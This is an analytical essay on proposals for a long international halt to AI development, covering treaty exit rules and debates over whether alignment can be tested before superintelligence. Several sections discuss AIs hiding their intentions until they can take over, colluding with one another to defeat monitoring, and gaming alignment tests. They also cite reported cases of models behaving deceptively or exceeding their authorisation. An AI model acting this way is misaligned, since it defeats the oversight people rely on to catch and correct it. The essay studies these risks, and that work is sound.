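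A defender of the halt replied that the international body in charge could make exceptions. If a government's safety researchers needed more computing power for particular experiments, they could apply for it, an independent panel could check that they needed it, and the body could provide a data centre. This would be a reasonable way to handle a shortage of computing power, but it would help less with research on more capable AI systems, since the halt is mainly meant to stop anyone from training them.

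### What would have to be true

Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last until AI development is "no longer catastrophically dangerous". They leave the details open, but suggest that governments might lift the restrictions when:

- alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in their field;
- there is an established consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence;
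- strong controls exist against misuse and against the spread of dangerous systems;
- governments have created a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution.

Leaders could add further requirements, for example that they must first have dealt with unemployment or the concentration of power.

Requiring a long record of success almost rules out a short halt. If researchers had to show five years of success after finding a method, then with the original spread a five-year halt could never be enough, and a 20-year halt would be enough in 59% of cases instead of 65%. This exaggerates the delay, because researchers would build up part of the record while still looking for the method. Still, anyone who accepts the condition has already rejected a pause of a year or two, however hard they think alignment is.

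It's less clear whose consensus would count. MIRI said in 2024 that it did not expect to convince a supermajority of "bureaucratically-legible" AI experts, meaning people a government would recognise as experts. Governments would presumably ask these people. If they continue to think better of current methods than MIRI does, they could declare alignment solved while MIRI's researchers still expected everyone to die. Requiring a consensus guards against a single overconfident company, but it doesn't help much if the whole field is overconfident.

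Barnett and Scher imagine a joint international project, modelled on the European particle physics laboratory CERN, that would develop advanced AI slowly and cautiously. Governments would also permit more kinds of AI work as people came to understand the systems better. The halt might therefore have no single end date. Private companies might never regain the right to compete to build superintelligence, even after the joint project had built it.

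Some critics think that MIRI still lacks a proper exit plan. A defender answered that the agreement creates a body which can judge for itself once researchers produce credible safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe). The defender added that it makes sense to leave the details to people at that time, who will know more than we do. The critic replied that a plan is not a good way out if it slows down the research it depends on. The defender is probably right that nobody can write the test for a safe superintelligence today. But governments can decide today who will have a vote, and MIRI's two drafts assign votes quite differently.

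### Who would decide

MIRI recognised in 2024 that regulators might struggle to tell when "it's now safe to move forward on AI capabilities". It mentioned Soares's proposal to avoid the problem by enhancing human minds instead of building AI from scratch, partly because success would be easier to recognise.

Neither draft treaty includes the exit conditions in its articles on duration and revision. Legally, the halt would end when the governments with the necessary votes agreed to end it, whatever the state of alignment research.

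In the draft treaty for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an amendment requires the acceptance of every party. A quicker procedure applies if the treaty's Executive Council recommends the change, but any country can still block it by objecting within 90 days. One small state could therefore keep the ban on superintelligence in force for ever. The technical limits, such as the maximum size of a training run, are far easier to change. The treaty agency's staff would propose a new limit, and a simple majority of the 15-member council could approve it. The council needs only ten members present to vote, so six votes could be enough. The council could not change the basic purpose of an article this way, but under pressure it could loosen the halt a great deal without amending the ban.

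Scher and colleagues give the decision to a much smaller group. Their Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can admit others later. The council amends the agreement by consensus, and the remaining countries can only make recommendations. The two governments could end the halt in its third year even if no alignment method was close. Either could also prolong it after researchers had found a good method, perhaps because it expected the other to gain more from resuming. Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. The rule works if only one of the two governments is under pressure, but not if AI companies in both countries are lobbying to end the halt.

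Both drafts call for a review conference every three years, and both allow a country to withdraw with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests". This wording comes from older arms control treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention also uses it, but requires only 90 days' notice. During the 12 months, the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making the chips. After it left, other countries could still act against it if it worked towards superintelligence.

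Treaties of unlimited duration are common, but they don't always last longer than treaties that begin with a limited term. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban intermediate-range missiles with no time limit, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in 1970 for a limited term. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and it is still in force.

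Scher and colleagues also describe a way the halt could end badly. If world leaders came to fear that a secret project would build superintelligence despite the agreement, they might have to weigh that risk against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They could then end the halt even though none of the conditions for ending it had been met.

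## The premise that there is only one chance

Engineers usually make machines safe by learning from earlier ones that failed. They deliberately crash cars into walls, and after a plane accident investigators study the wreckage so designers can change the next model. The first premise of the case for a long halt is that engineers could not learn this way from an AI strong enough to overpower humanity, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to study it.

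Yudkowsky set out the premise in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The "first critical try" is his term for the first time anyone runs an AI that is able to kill everyone. An AI might be able to do this if it could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. People can learn a great deal from weaker systems and survive the mistakes they make with them, but after a mistake on the first critical try they may not get to try again.

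In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into two periods, Before and After. In the Before period, developers can retrain a misbehaving AI or switch it off. In the After period, the AI would succeed if it tried to kill them or to stop them from changing its goals. Developers can test their alignment methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second, on the first attempt. The supplement compares this to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. His colleagues could first make him mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good behaviour there is poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

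In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that nearly all of the difficulty is in leaving any survivors at all. He also thinks people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

### Why success with weak systems might not carry over

Some problems may not appear until an AI is already dangerous. If an AI wants something its developers don't want, and understands its situation, it has good reason to behave well for as long as they can retrain it. A weaker AI wouldn't think of this, so developers can't use one to practise handling the problem. Yudkowsky suggests guessing that about half of all problems would naturally first appear after deliberate deception does. He has no list of problems to count, so by "half" he means only that there may be many.

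Developers could try to make the later problems appear early, for instance by convincing a weak AI that it can seize power and training it not to. According to *AGI Ruin*, they would have to foresee every dangerous problem, reproduce each one in the right form, and find solutions that still work on the real problems. Yudkowsky and Soares add in the supplement that an AI that is fooled by a fake weapon is a different AI from one that can build a real weapon and understands it in detail.

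Yudkowsky also argues from human evolution, the only known case in which a process like training produced general intelligence. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and for a long time human desires mostly served that end. Then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, people invented contraception and much other technology. He expects a sharp gain in AI capability to break many safeguards at once in the same way. However, this is a single case, and developers can inspect and correct an AI while it is weak, which natural selection could not do with early humans.

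### Newton's mechanics and the aliens' bargain

The supplement includes a comparison from physics. Before anyone has discovered Newtonian mechanics, aliens offer Earth a bargain. If people make a delivery to another star, they will receive great wealth, but if they try and fail, the aliens will destroy Earth. Scientists then discover Newton's laws, confirm them in a thousand areas, and ask permission to send the delivery.

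They would fail, because Newton's laws break down near the speed of light. The only warnings would be small anomalies. Light seems to travel at the same speed in every direction at all times of year, it bends around the sun during eclipses, and Mercury's closest point to the sun shifts slightly more than Newton's laws predict. A regulator would have to refuse permission because of details like these, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a realistic regulator could tell that it had to. They say this is partly why they have little hope for an international coalition and want the world to back off from the problem entirely. Their position fits badly with MIRI's exit conditions, which rely on expert consensus and allow a joint international project.

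Physics has an example of how misleading a good record can be. Newton's formula for the energy of a moving object is wrong by about two parts in a hundred million at Mercury's speed, but at 90% of the speed of light, the true energy is more than three times what the formula gives.

But the aliens' bargain leaves out test flights. Scientists who could launch faster and faster probes would discover the problem long before they risked the delivery, because the formula is already wrong by about 0.75% at a tenth of the speed of light. Critics of the premise expect AI developers to learn in the same way. The comparison best supports Yudkowsky and Soares if developers can't learn this way, either because capability increases suddenly or because an AI, unlike a probe, may hide the error.

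### From one chance to a long halt

Engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with some space probes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to robust tools and strong predictive theories. If developers can't learn by trial and error how an AI will behave After, they need a theory that predicts which differences from Before will matter.

*AGI Ruin* says alignment researchers have no general way to check what goal an AI has ended up with, as opposed to how it behaves. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent mathematical description of an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself.

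In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares title their chapter on how AI companies approach alignment "An Alchemy, Not a Science". Alchemists had recipes that sometimes did useful things, but they had no theory to explain why their methods would never turn lead into gold. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier (2025) objects that Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about alchemists, whose texts contained more laboratory notes than grand theorizing. She is probably right about the history, but this hardly weakens the comparison, since alchemists who kept careful notes still couldn't make gold.

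Yudkowsky thinks that the missing theory might be simple. He writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He compares the textbook's contents to an improvement in neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI. For decades, most neural networks used a fragile mathematical function, the sigmoid, inside each artificial neuron. The function max(*x*, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero, is much simpler and works much better, but researchers took decades to discover it and establish its value. The example gives a reason to expect a long wait, but not to be sure of one, because somebody could have thought of such a simple idea at any time.

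Whether having only one chance justifies a long halt therefore depends on how slowly the theory would develop. Even an unlimited halt would leave people with only one chance. *AGI Ruin* says that either a time limit or a single critical try would be an enormous challenge on its own. A halt removes only the time limit, so it is useful only if researchers learn enough during it to make the single try much more likely to succeed.

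### Whether gradual progress gives more chances

Collier thinks the claim that humanity gets only one chance depends on a sudden leap. If AI progress is fast but continuous, she expects developers to have more than one chance. She complains that the book barely defends a sudden leap, and recalls that Yudkowsky once predicted AIs would pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein. They have spent years in between. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) cites Go, at which AI went within about a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. But Go is a single game, and Collier's example is closer to the general ability that matters. Her example is weaker evidence about the years ahead, though, if AI is now speeding up its own development, as Amodei reports.

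Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, makes a similar objection in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). He considers the book's division between Before and After too sharp, because different AI skills pass the human level at different times and people equipped with AI also become more powerful as AI improves. In his version of the Bob story, there are many generations of Bobs, and each gets more responsibility than the last, from an intern's work to running a town and then a province. For the disaster to come as a surprise, every generation would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak doesn't rule out catastrophe, but he expects it would come after a series of growing failures, so that people would have "had many shots and missed them all".

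Barak also points out that nobody fully understands Microsoft Windows, with its tens of millions of lines of code, but people can use and shape it. This example supports Yudkowsky's argument better than Barak's, because Microsoft repairs Windows after somebody finds a flaw, often by exploiting it. People could not repair a superintelligence that way if they had only one chance.

Yudkowsky replied to Barak that even if failures change continuously from ones people can learn from to one that "kills the observer", methods must still work both before and after that change. He also told Collier that his arguments don't depend on a sudden leap. He is right that gradual progress still leaves a first critical try, but it could make the last harmless system very similar to the first dangerous one, which would make success more likely.

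That depends on whether an AI's behaviour changes as smoothly as its abilities. A reader of Barak's review imagined an AI whose estimate of its own chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day. If it tries to take over only once the estimate reaches 23%, it will look harmless for 22 days, although nothing about it has changed abruptly. If developers can trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, it will act on day 18 instead, and they will have an 82% chance of stopping it and learning from the attempt. Gradual progress would then give them a second chance, but at an 18% risk of takeover.

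Another reader of the review suggested that AIs might learn to reliably hide their intentions long before they can take over. Researchers could then study only the AIs that are worse at deception, which may differ from the skilled ones in important ways. Barak agreed that this is one of the harder things to study, but still expected useful results, even if they showed that the problem gets worse as models grow.

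In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), Buck Shlegeris argues that Yudkowsky and Soares neglect the chances to reduce risk on the way to superintelligence. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. He accepts that methods can't be tested under the real conditions, but points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. To show that a method will fail, critics have to say which difference will break it. The difference he suggests is that the AI may be secretly working against its developers. If they could be confident that it wasn't, he would worry much less about giving it more power. This narrows the problem but doesn't solve it, because developers would still need a way to gain that confidence about an AI that might be deceiving them.

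### Several AIs watching one another

Developers could also have several AIs check one another, so that no single system could take over unnoticed. Barak notes that if many copies or several companies' models were all deciding whether to escape, people would probably catch some of them.

*AGI Ruin* predicts that sufficiently intelligent systems would cooperate with each other rather than keep each other in check. Suppose one AI secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and another, which secretly wants paperclips, has to check the first one's designs. The designer could promise half the universe to any checker that approves them. If the checker can verify the promise by reading the designer's code, both gain by deceiving the humans, who can't read that code well enough to join the bargain. This is a reason not to rely on rivalry between superintelligences, but it doesn't apply to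 AIs too weak to verify each other's promises. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the checking scheme would face its first real test only After.

### If some of the methods carry over

In an exchange with Shlegeris, Yudkowsky supposed that 24 things change between AIs whose failures people survive and AIs whose failures kill them. In his scenario, researchers notice early signs of twelve changes, foresee six more and reproduce them in the laboratory, and miss the last six. Yudkowsky concluded that everyone would die even if two thirds of the researchers' solutions still worked after these six surprises. One reader replied that two thirds should be enough if the solutions back one another up, since a single working monitor could expose a plotting AI.

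These conclusions differ because they make different assumptions about how the safeguards work together. Suppose that developers have three safeguards, each equally likely to keep working After (the numbers are invented):

| Chance that each safeguard carries over | All three must work | Any one is enough, and they fail independently | Any one is enough, but a single surprise has a 20% chance of defeating all three |
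|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 88% | 70% |
| 67% | 30% | 96% | 77% |
| 90% | 73% | 99.9% | 80% |

If three independent safeguards each have a two-thirds chance of working, the chance of survival is about 30% if all three must work and 96% if any one is enough. If one surprise can defeat all the safeguards, improving them separately helps very little beyond a certain point. An AI that has worked out how its developers monitor it could be such a surprise.

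Alignment would also have to succeed repeatedly, because each new generation of superintelligence could be misaligned even if the last one wasn't, and people couldn't recover from even one failure. If alignment had an independent 95% chance of working on each generation, there would be about a 60% chance that all of the first ten were safe. At 99% each, the chance would be about 90%. This estimate is too pessimistic if an aligned superintelligence would protect people from its successors, but it shows that advancing in many small steps isn't automatically safe.

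Partial carry-over can therefore leave a serious risk. Shlegeris says he would entirely agree with a weaker book arguing that survival is uncertain and that AI developers are not on track to justify confidence in their systems. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier also agreed that there is "an unacceptably high chance we might all die", and said she was disputing only the claim that current plans will *necessarily* fail. But neither concludes that AI development should stop for decades, and Shlegeris prefers more incremental measures. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill wrote that somebody could logically believe in a 10% chance of ruin that only a global moratorium would reduce, but that he knew nobody who did.

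If the carry-over is partial, the length of a halt depends on how quickly research lowers the risk and on how much risk people will accept. If the risk started at 30% and each year of research removed a fifth of what remained, it would fall to 10% after about five years and to 1% after about fifteen. The premise matters here because people should accept much less risk of a mistake they can't undo.

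However, a halt would prevent some of the experiments that make methods carry over to more capable systems. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on gradual AI progress, lists systems that could exist between today's and the dangerous ones, such as AIs that try to deceive people but are bad at it. Researchers could learn a lot from these. A halt well short of superintelligence, like the one MIRI proposes, keeps everyone further from the danger, but it also means that a theory has to apply to systems less like the ones researchers have tested. Building the intermediate systems makes sense only if they become informative before they become dangerous, which gradual progress alone doesn't guarantee.

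### The record of current models

Developers' present methods clearly work to some extent. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, tried to break up a journalist's marriage and then sent jealous, furious messages. Collier points out that two years later ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and such open hostility had become extremely rare. In September 2026 Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of its new Claude Opus 5.5 as "low".

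Developers still can't reliably prevent behaviour they don't want. Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had shown problems with deception and had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. The episode supports Barak's prediction that failures would become visible before an AI could take over, since the company noticed one and held the model back. It also supports the other side, because a leading company's best methods had failed on a model that nobody supposes could overpower humanity.

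We can't infer from either model how a superintelligence would behave, since neither has had a real opportunity to take control of the world. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults might disappear with better training, or more capable models might only learn to hide them. Anthropic gave its "low" rating to a model that people can still retrain, and the rating depends on tests that may miss some kinds of misalignment. Barak and his colleagues had already reported some tendency in models to pursue covert goals. One of his co-authors, commenting on his review, expected the rate of *observed* misbehaviour to fall to zero by default as models get better at recognising tests, "and it will seem like progress".

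Passing an alignment test becomes weaker evidence of alignment as an AI gets better at deception. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to be aligned or secretly misaligned, and that an aligned model passes the test 95% of the time. If a misaligned model that is bad at deception passes 20% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is aligned from 50% to 83%. If a misaligned model is good enough at deception to pass 95% of the time, the chance stays at 50%.

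Barak asked what evidence from current models would change the minds of people who hold the book's view. One reader wanted models to have almost no failures on safety tests, though another warned that driving down the observed failure rate could itself be misleading. As an alternative, the first reader suggested a complete explanation of the workings of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. That would test theory without requiring researchers to build anything dangerous.

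## Research that more people cannot hurry

Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that predicts how a superintelligence will behave, because people would have only one chance with it. Nobody has such a theory. A government could pay for more researchers to get one sooner, which helps if they can divide the work, but not if each step depends on the result of the one before. The time that steps like these take is called serial research time. People who want a halt of decades expect alignment to need a lot of it, so they measure the remaining work in years rather than in researchers or money.

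Suppose that alignment would take 60 years at today's staffing, and that 40% of this time is serial. (Both figures are invented.) The serial part takes 24 years however many people work on it. Researchers can divide the rest among themselves, so with *n* times the staff the total is 24 + 36/*n* years. Twice the staff would finish in 42 years, and ten times the staff in about 28. A hundred times the staff would save only about three more years, and even unlimited staff could not finish in less than 24. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run on more processors.

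The answer changes a great deal with the serial share:

| Serial share of the 60 years | Twice the staff | Ten times the staff | Unlimited staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 years | 11 years | 6 years |
| 40% | 42 years | 28 years | 24 years |
| 70% | 51 years | 44 years | 42 years |

Someone who thinks the top row is accurate should mostly want to recruit more researchers, and perhaps a halt of about ten years. If the bottom row is accurate, hiring hardly helps. Nobody has measured what share of alignment work is serial, and it is hard to see how anyone could before the work is done.

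Nate Soares made the argument in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He was arguing against researchers who defend making AI more capable by saying that their work helps alignment even more. In his hypothetical example, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each. Four people could work on these at the same time, but this tenth of the work would still take at least 25 years, however many people joined. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 26 years, Soares considers it a "death sentence" to bring it forward by two years, even in exchange for all 900 person-years of the other work.

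Soares argued that a crowd of brilliant people can't do 25 years of serial work in five. He was answering an imagined opponent who concedes that few calendar years will remain once dangerous AI is close, but expects far more researcher-years because the best minds will then turn to alignment. Amodei's hope for "an extra year or two" of concentrated work is quite similar to this opponent's view.

### Why the theory might come slowly

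Soares thinks people can easily share the work of observing how AI systems behave. With good tools for looking inside a model, many people could study a single artificial mind. He thinks adding people speeds up theoretical work far less, for two reasons. Some ideas seem to require one person to go away for several years and rebuild a field's concepts, as Einstein did for general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck did for algebraic geometry. Fields also tend to develop around slightly wrong concepts, until students arrive who have learned enough to see the problem and are young enough to approach it differently. If alignment needs three such rounds, Soares thinks even 25 years would be fast.

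The history of physics only partly supports Soares. Einstein needed about eight years, from 1907 to 1915, to develop general relativity, which is too long for a crash programme but much less than a generation. Quantum mechanics looks more like Soares's pattern. Max Planck introduced the idea that energy comes in discrete amounts in 1900, and Werner Heisenberg, who was born the following year, published the first working version of the theory in 1925. But Erwin Schrödinger found an equivalent version within months, at 38, so although the theory took a quarter of a century, it did not strictly need a new generation.

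A science can also take longer to develop than its serial time. Sadi Carnot published the central idea of the second law of thermodynamics in 1824, in a short book about steam engines that hardly anyone read. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson gave the law a sound basis around 1850. Scientists neglected Carnot's idea for many of the years in between, and a larger field with a reason to hurry might have avoided that delay.

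Adding researchers can shorten even a step that looks serial, if the step is a search rather than a long construction. Suppose a lone researcher would need 25 years on average to find the right concept, with the same chance of success every year. Ten people searching independently would need two and a half years on average. But if the concept takes one person 25 years of thinking to build, adding nine more people doesn't help. Even in a search, independence is hard to achieve, because people who share a mistaken assumption will all look in the same wrong place.

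One of Soares's readers objected that his examples all came from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually serial, whereas engineers have made rapid progress in wartime by working in parallel. Another reader replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because people have "no idea what would be involved in doing it even in principle", but that an enormous number of engineers could help once somebody has worked that out. If this is right, a few people would spend much of a long halt slowly working out what alignment involves, and extra money would matter mainly at the end.

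### Estimates from nothing to a century

Estimates of how long alignment would take range from almost no time to about a hundred years. None of the figures below comes from a survey or a forecasting tournament, and most appear in passing in arguments about other topics.

In TIME, Yudkowsky got his estimate of 30 years or more for safety research by halving the 60-odd years that AI had taken. Researchers spent much of that time waiting for computers fast enough to train large neural networks, and a theory of alignment might not depend on faster hardware at all. But AI safety has attracted far fewer people and far less money than AI, so it could also take more than half as long. The comparison is too loose to show that 30 years is more likely than 10 or 60.

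In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that he thinks people could solve alignment in a century if they had unlimited retries. A halt would give them the time but not the retries, so by his reasoning a century might not be enough. He also imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future, to illustrate how simple the solutions may be rather than to forecast when people will find them.

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, wrote *The Compendium* (2024) with Miotti, Gabriel Alfour and two others to gather the arguments about the AI race in one place. Discussing it in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, he said that no private corporation should be building AGI, "at least not in the foreseeable future". Asked whether anyone ever should, he named no date and said that humanity should decide democratically, not him. On this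 view, a finished theory of alignment would not be enough to justify building AGI without a democratic decision to do so.

Some researchers now think the wait should be very short or that none is needed. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer, for its article *No, alignment isn't solved*, that he had quit his AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work, since he expects current strategies to be enough. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. The change is striking because in 2024 Miotti had held up Dalrymple's work as an example of the careful science he wanted. Still, a 5% chance of extinction is hardly a reason to stop alignment research, and the Transformer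 article describes some of the biggest problems as far from solved.

The most detailed attempt to measure the remaining work is an essay, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment* (2026). It starts from a scale drawn by Chris Olah of Anthropic, on which alignment might turn out to be trivial, as hard as the steam engine, as hard as the Apollo programme, as hard as P versus NP, or impossible. (P versus NP is a famous open question in mathematics: whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly.) The essay estimates how much labour went into each:

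| Problem | Person-years of work | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | About 3.5 million | About 70 years |
| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 so far | 55 years, unsolved |
| AI safety | 3,600–27,000 so far | 25 years, unfinished |

These numbers are very rough. They come from asking Claude and ChatGPT to research the question, and in one case the ranges the two gave for AI safety did not overlap. But the table supports Soares's main point whichever estimates one prefers, because labour and calendar time have little to do with each other. Making steam engines safe took less than a hundredth of the labour of reaching the Moon but nearly three times as long. P versus NP has had about as much work as steam engine safety had received by the 1870s, and it is still unsolved because few people are able to work on it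 and nobody knows how to divide it up.

The essay's guess is that alignment is 10% to 20% done. If people have put in about 10,000 person-years, near the middle of the range, 40,000 to 90,000 remain. That would take 2,000 researchers 20 to 45 years, or 20,000 researchers 2 to 4.5 years, if they could divide up all the work. So the share of the work that must be done in sequence again matters more than the total.

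The essay disagrees with Soares on that question. It argues that safety work in most fields, such as aircraft or nuclear plants, means adding precautions and patching gaps until the result is safe enough, and seldom depends on a single very hard discovery. Many people can share such work, so the essay's first recommendation is to more than double the field's growth rate. But it does not rule out that the patching depends on a missing theory, as air safety depended on knowing how air flows over a wing. It also concludes that alignment is not on course to be finished before superintelligence arrives, and favors gaining more time if possible.

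### Thermometers, boilers and bombs

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Miotti compared measuring intelligence to measuring temperature. People needed more than a century to develop a good thermometer, and about 250 years to develop a measure of temperature grounded in theory. Around 1600, Galileo and others built thermoscopes, tubes without a scale in which liquid moved as the air grew warmer or colder. Sealed thermometers existed by the 1650s. Daniel Fahrenheit made his mercury thermometer in 1714 and published his scale in 1724. In 1848 Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale that did not depend on the substance in the tube.

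Only a handful of people worked on thermometers, and they were in no particular hurry, so these dates may be too pessimistic a guide to what twenty years of work on AI could achieve. The dates are also somewhat encouraging for Miotti, because useful thermometers came long before anyone understood what temperature was. Regulators might likewise get a useful measure of AI capability well before a science of intelligence exists. As a first step that needs no theory, Miotti suggested giving AI systems the same jobs as remote workers and seeing exactly where they fail. This would help governments decide where to set a cap, but it would help much less with alignment, because measuring an AI's capability doesn't show what it is trying to do.

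The podcast's host objected that inventors usually tinker first and work out the theory afterwards, as with the steam engine. Miotti agreed that companies are building AI this way now, but said they can't make it safe this way, because people can learn from a factory explosion only if most of them survive it. The history of boilers weakens his answer a little. According to *How Hard a Problem is Alignment*, engineers had to invent a new area of physics, but most of the labour went into better valves, materials and inspections, all serving the simple rule that the pressure must never get high enough to burst the boiler. But if alignment has a rule like that, nobody has found it yet, and engineers learned about boilers from a great many explosions.

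Nuclear physics matured much faster. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor four years later, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. Miotti points out that the bomb's makers had a theory that let them calculate beforehand whether it would set fire to the atmosphere, whereas AI developers have no way to do such a calculation. Even with a good theory, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients, and in 1954 it exploded with about two and a half times the expected force.

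Nuclear physics took nearly fifty years to produce the bomb if we count from Henri Becquerel's discovery of radioactivity in 1896, but under seven from a later starting date. The age of alignment research also depends on the starting date. Yudkowsky was writing about friendly AI in 2001, but most researchers began to think about aligning language models only after 2022. Critics are right that the comparisons are hand-picked, since people can cite thermometry to support a long halt or the bomb to support a short one, and can also choose the starting date.

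Grace (2020) offers less selective evidence. Her group looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends. It found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at once, measured by the earlier trend, and five more that each brought between ten and a hundred years' worth. So slow progress in the past doesn't guarantee slow progress in the future. But the group was looking for abrupt progress, so the count doesn't show how common it is, and a jump in what a technology can do doesn't necessarily mean a jump in how well people understand it.

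### Whether research would stall without stronger models

MIRI's own record is a more awkward problem for the case than the choice of comparisons. Its researchers had roughly two decades of serial time for mostly theoretical work, nearly as much as Soares's example calls for, and they did not solve alignment.

They also spent some of it on a kind of AI that nobody went on to build. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes how safety work in the 2000s drew on decision theory and treated an AI as a rational agent that acts to maximise expected value. This was a reasonable choice, since AI research in general was moving in the same direction. But developers produced today's models by training neural networks on huge amounts of text, and nobody writes down a value for them to maximise. A superintelligence may still behave more like the agents in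 the theory than a chatbot does. Even so, people who theorise decades ahead of a technology run a serious risk of getting its basic design wrong, and a long halt would require them to theorise that far ahead again.

Supporters of a halt can point again to how few people have worked on the problem. When OpenAI had about 400 employees, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* counted around seven researchers on its scalable alignment team, and found very little research anywhere with a plan for solving the core difficulties within five years. This is a fair answer, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument about serial time. If MIRI failed because it had too few staff, the work was less serial than Soares supposes. If more staff would not have helped, its two decades are evidence either that the problem needs much longer or that this kind of theory does not work. In *A note about differential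 technological development*, Soares himself called research into the foundations of agency neglected and worth expanding, but guessed that it would fail.

Critics of a pause, Nora Belrose among them, argue that alignment research may stall without stronger models to study. One of Soares's readers gave an example from interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do. The reader pointed out that people can't make sense of the filters that a small network learns from pictures of handwritten digits, but can mostly interpret those of a much larger network trained on photographs. Researchers who had only the small network might have studied it for decades and concluded that interpretability was hopeless. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment* likewise bases its estimate that alignment is at least 10% done overwhelmingly on progress from the last five years or so, when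 language models became powerful. The field also grew a lot in those years, so stronger models don't account for all of that progress.

Today's models are much stronger than the ones researchers learned these things from, and people still understand them poorly. By the essay's estimates, researchers have spent only about 100 to 1,200 person-years on the theory of how language models learn, so they could keep learning from existing models for a long time. Miotti would also recruit mathematicians to extend formal verification, in which people prove that a program meets its specification. Programmers have used it for some military helicopter and nuclear software, and it requires narrow AI at most. But proving something similar about a trained network is much harder, because somebody would first have to specify good behaviour precisely.

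This answers the claim that research would stall at once, but it doesn't show that researchers could finish with the models they have, since a superintelligence may have properties that none of those models have. Soares's imagined opponent would therefore keep developing AI until just before it became dangerous and pause then, when the models are most informative. Soares doubted that people would have much time left by then, because several groups tend to make the same discovery, researchers publish their insights, computer security is poor, and excited people persuade themselves that it is fine to go on. A treaty that halted everyone at that point would deal with some of these dangers, but stolen models and secret projects would then need little further progress to cause a catastrophe.

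A treaty that holds would also remove one drawback of building a stronger model. In a race, every advance brings the deadline nearer and uses up serial time, which was Soares's complaint. With no deadline approaching, governments could allow one carefully guarded model that is somewhat more capable than the last, though it would carry some danger and some knowledge might leak. They may have to allow it, because if the last 6 of the 24 serial years in the invented example depend on models that the halt forbids, researchers will run out of useful steps after 18 years at the earliest, and extending an unchanged halt to 50 or 100 years would not get them any further.

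## Waiting for people of enhanced intelligence

If the missing theory of alignment is too hard for today's researchers, governments could use a long halt to produce more capable ones. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer this approach. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they answer "No", because somebody would probably find much cheaper ways to build AI or get around the ban. The best plan they can think of is to give biotechnology time to "augment human intelligence quite a lot", and then have the enhanced people attempt the step to superintelligence.

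Under this plan, the halt must last at least until people of enhanced intelligence have been produced and have done the research. The time needed for each step can be roughly estimated, but no one can do the same for alignment research in general.

### Researchers who seldom fool themselves

Yudkowsky and Soares say the bottleneck is that scientists are "too reliant on trial-and-error methods and incrementalism". In most fields this does little harm because people can repeat a failed experiment, but they can't repeat the first critical try. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want researchers so able that they would never expect an engineering project to finish on time and within budget unless it really would, and would never commit to a theory like Aristotle's physics just because everyone around them believed it.

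Both examples are about judgement. A researcher who thought ten times as fast but was just as overconfident would just reach a fatal design sooner.

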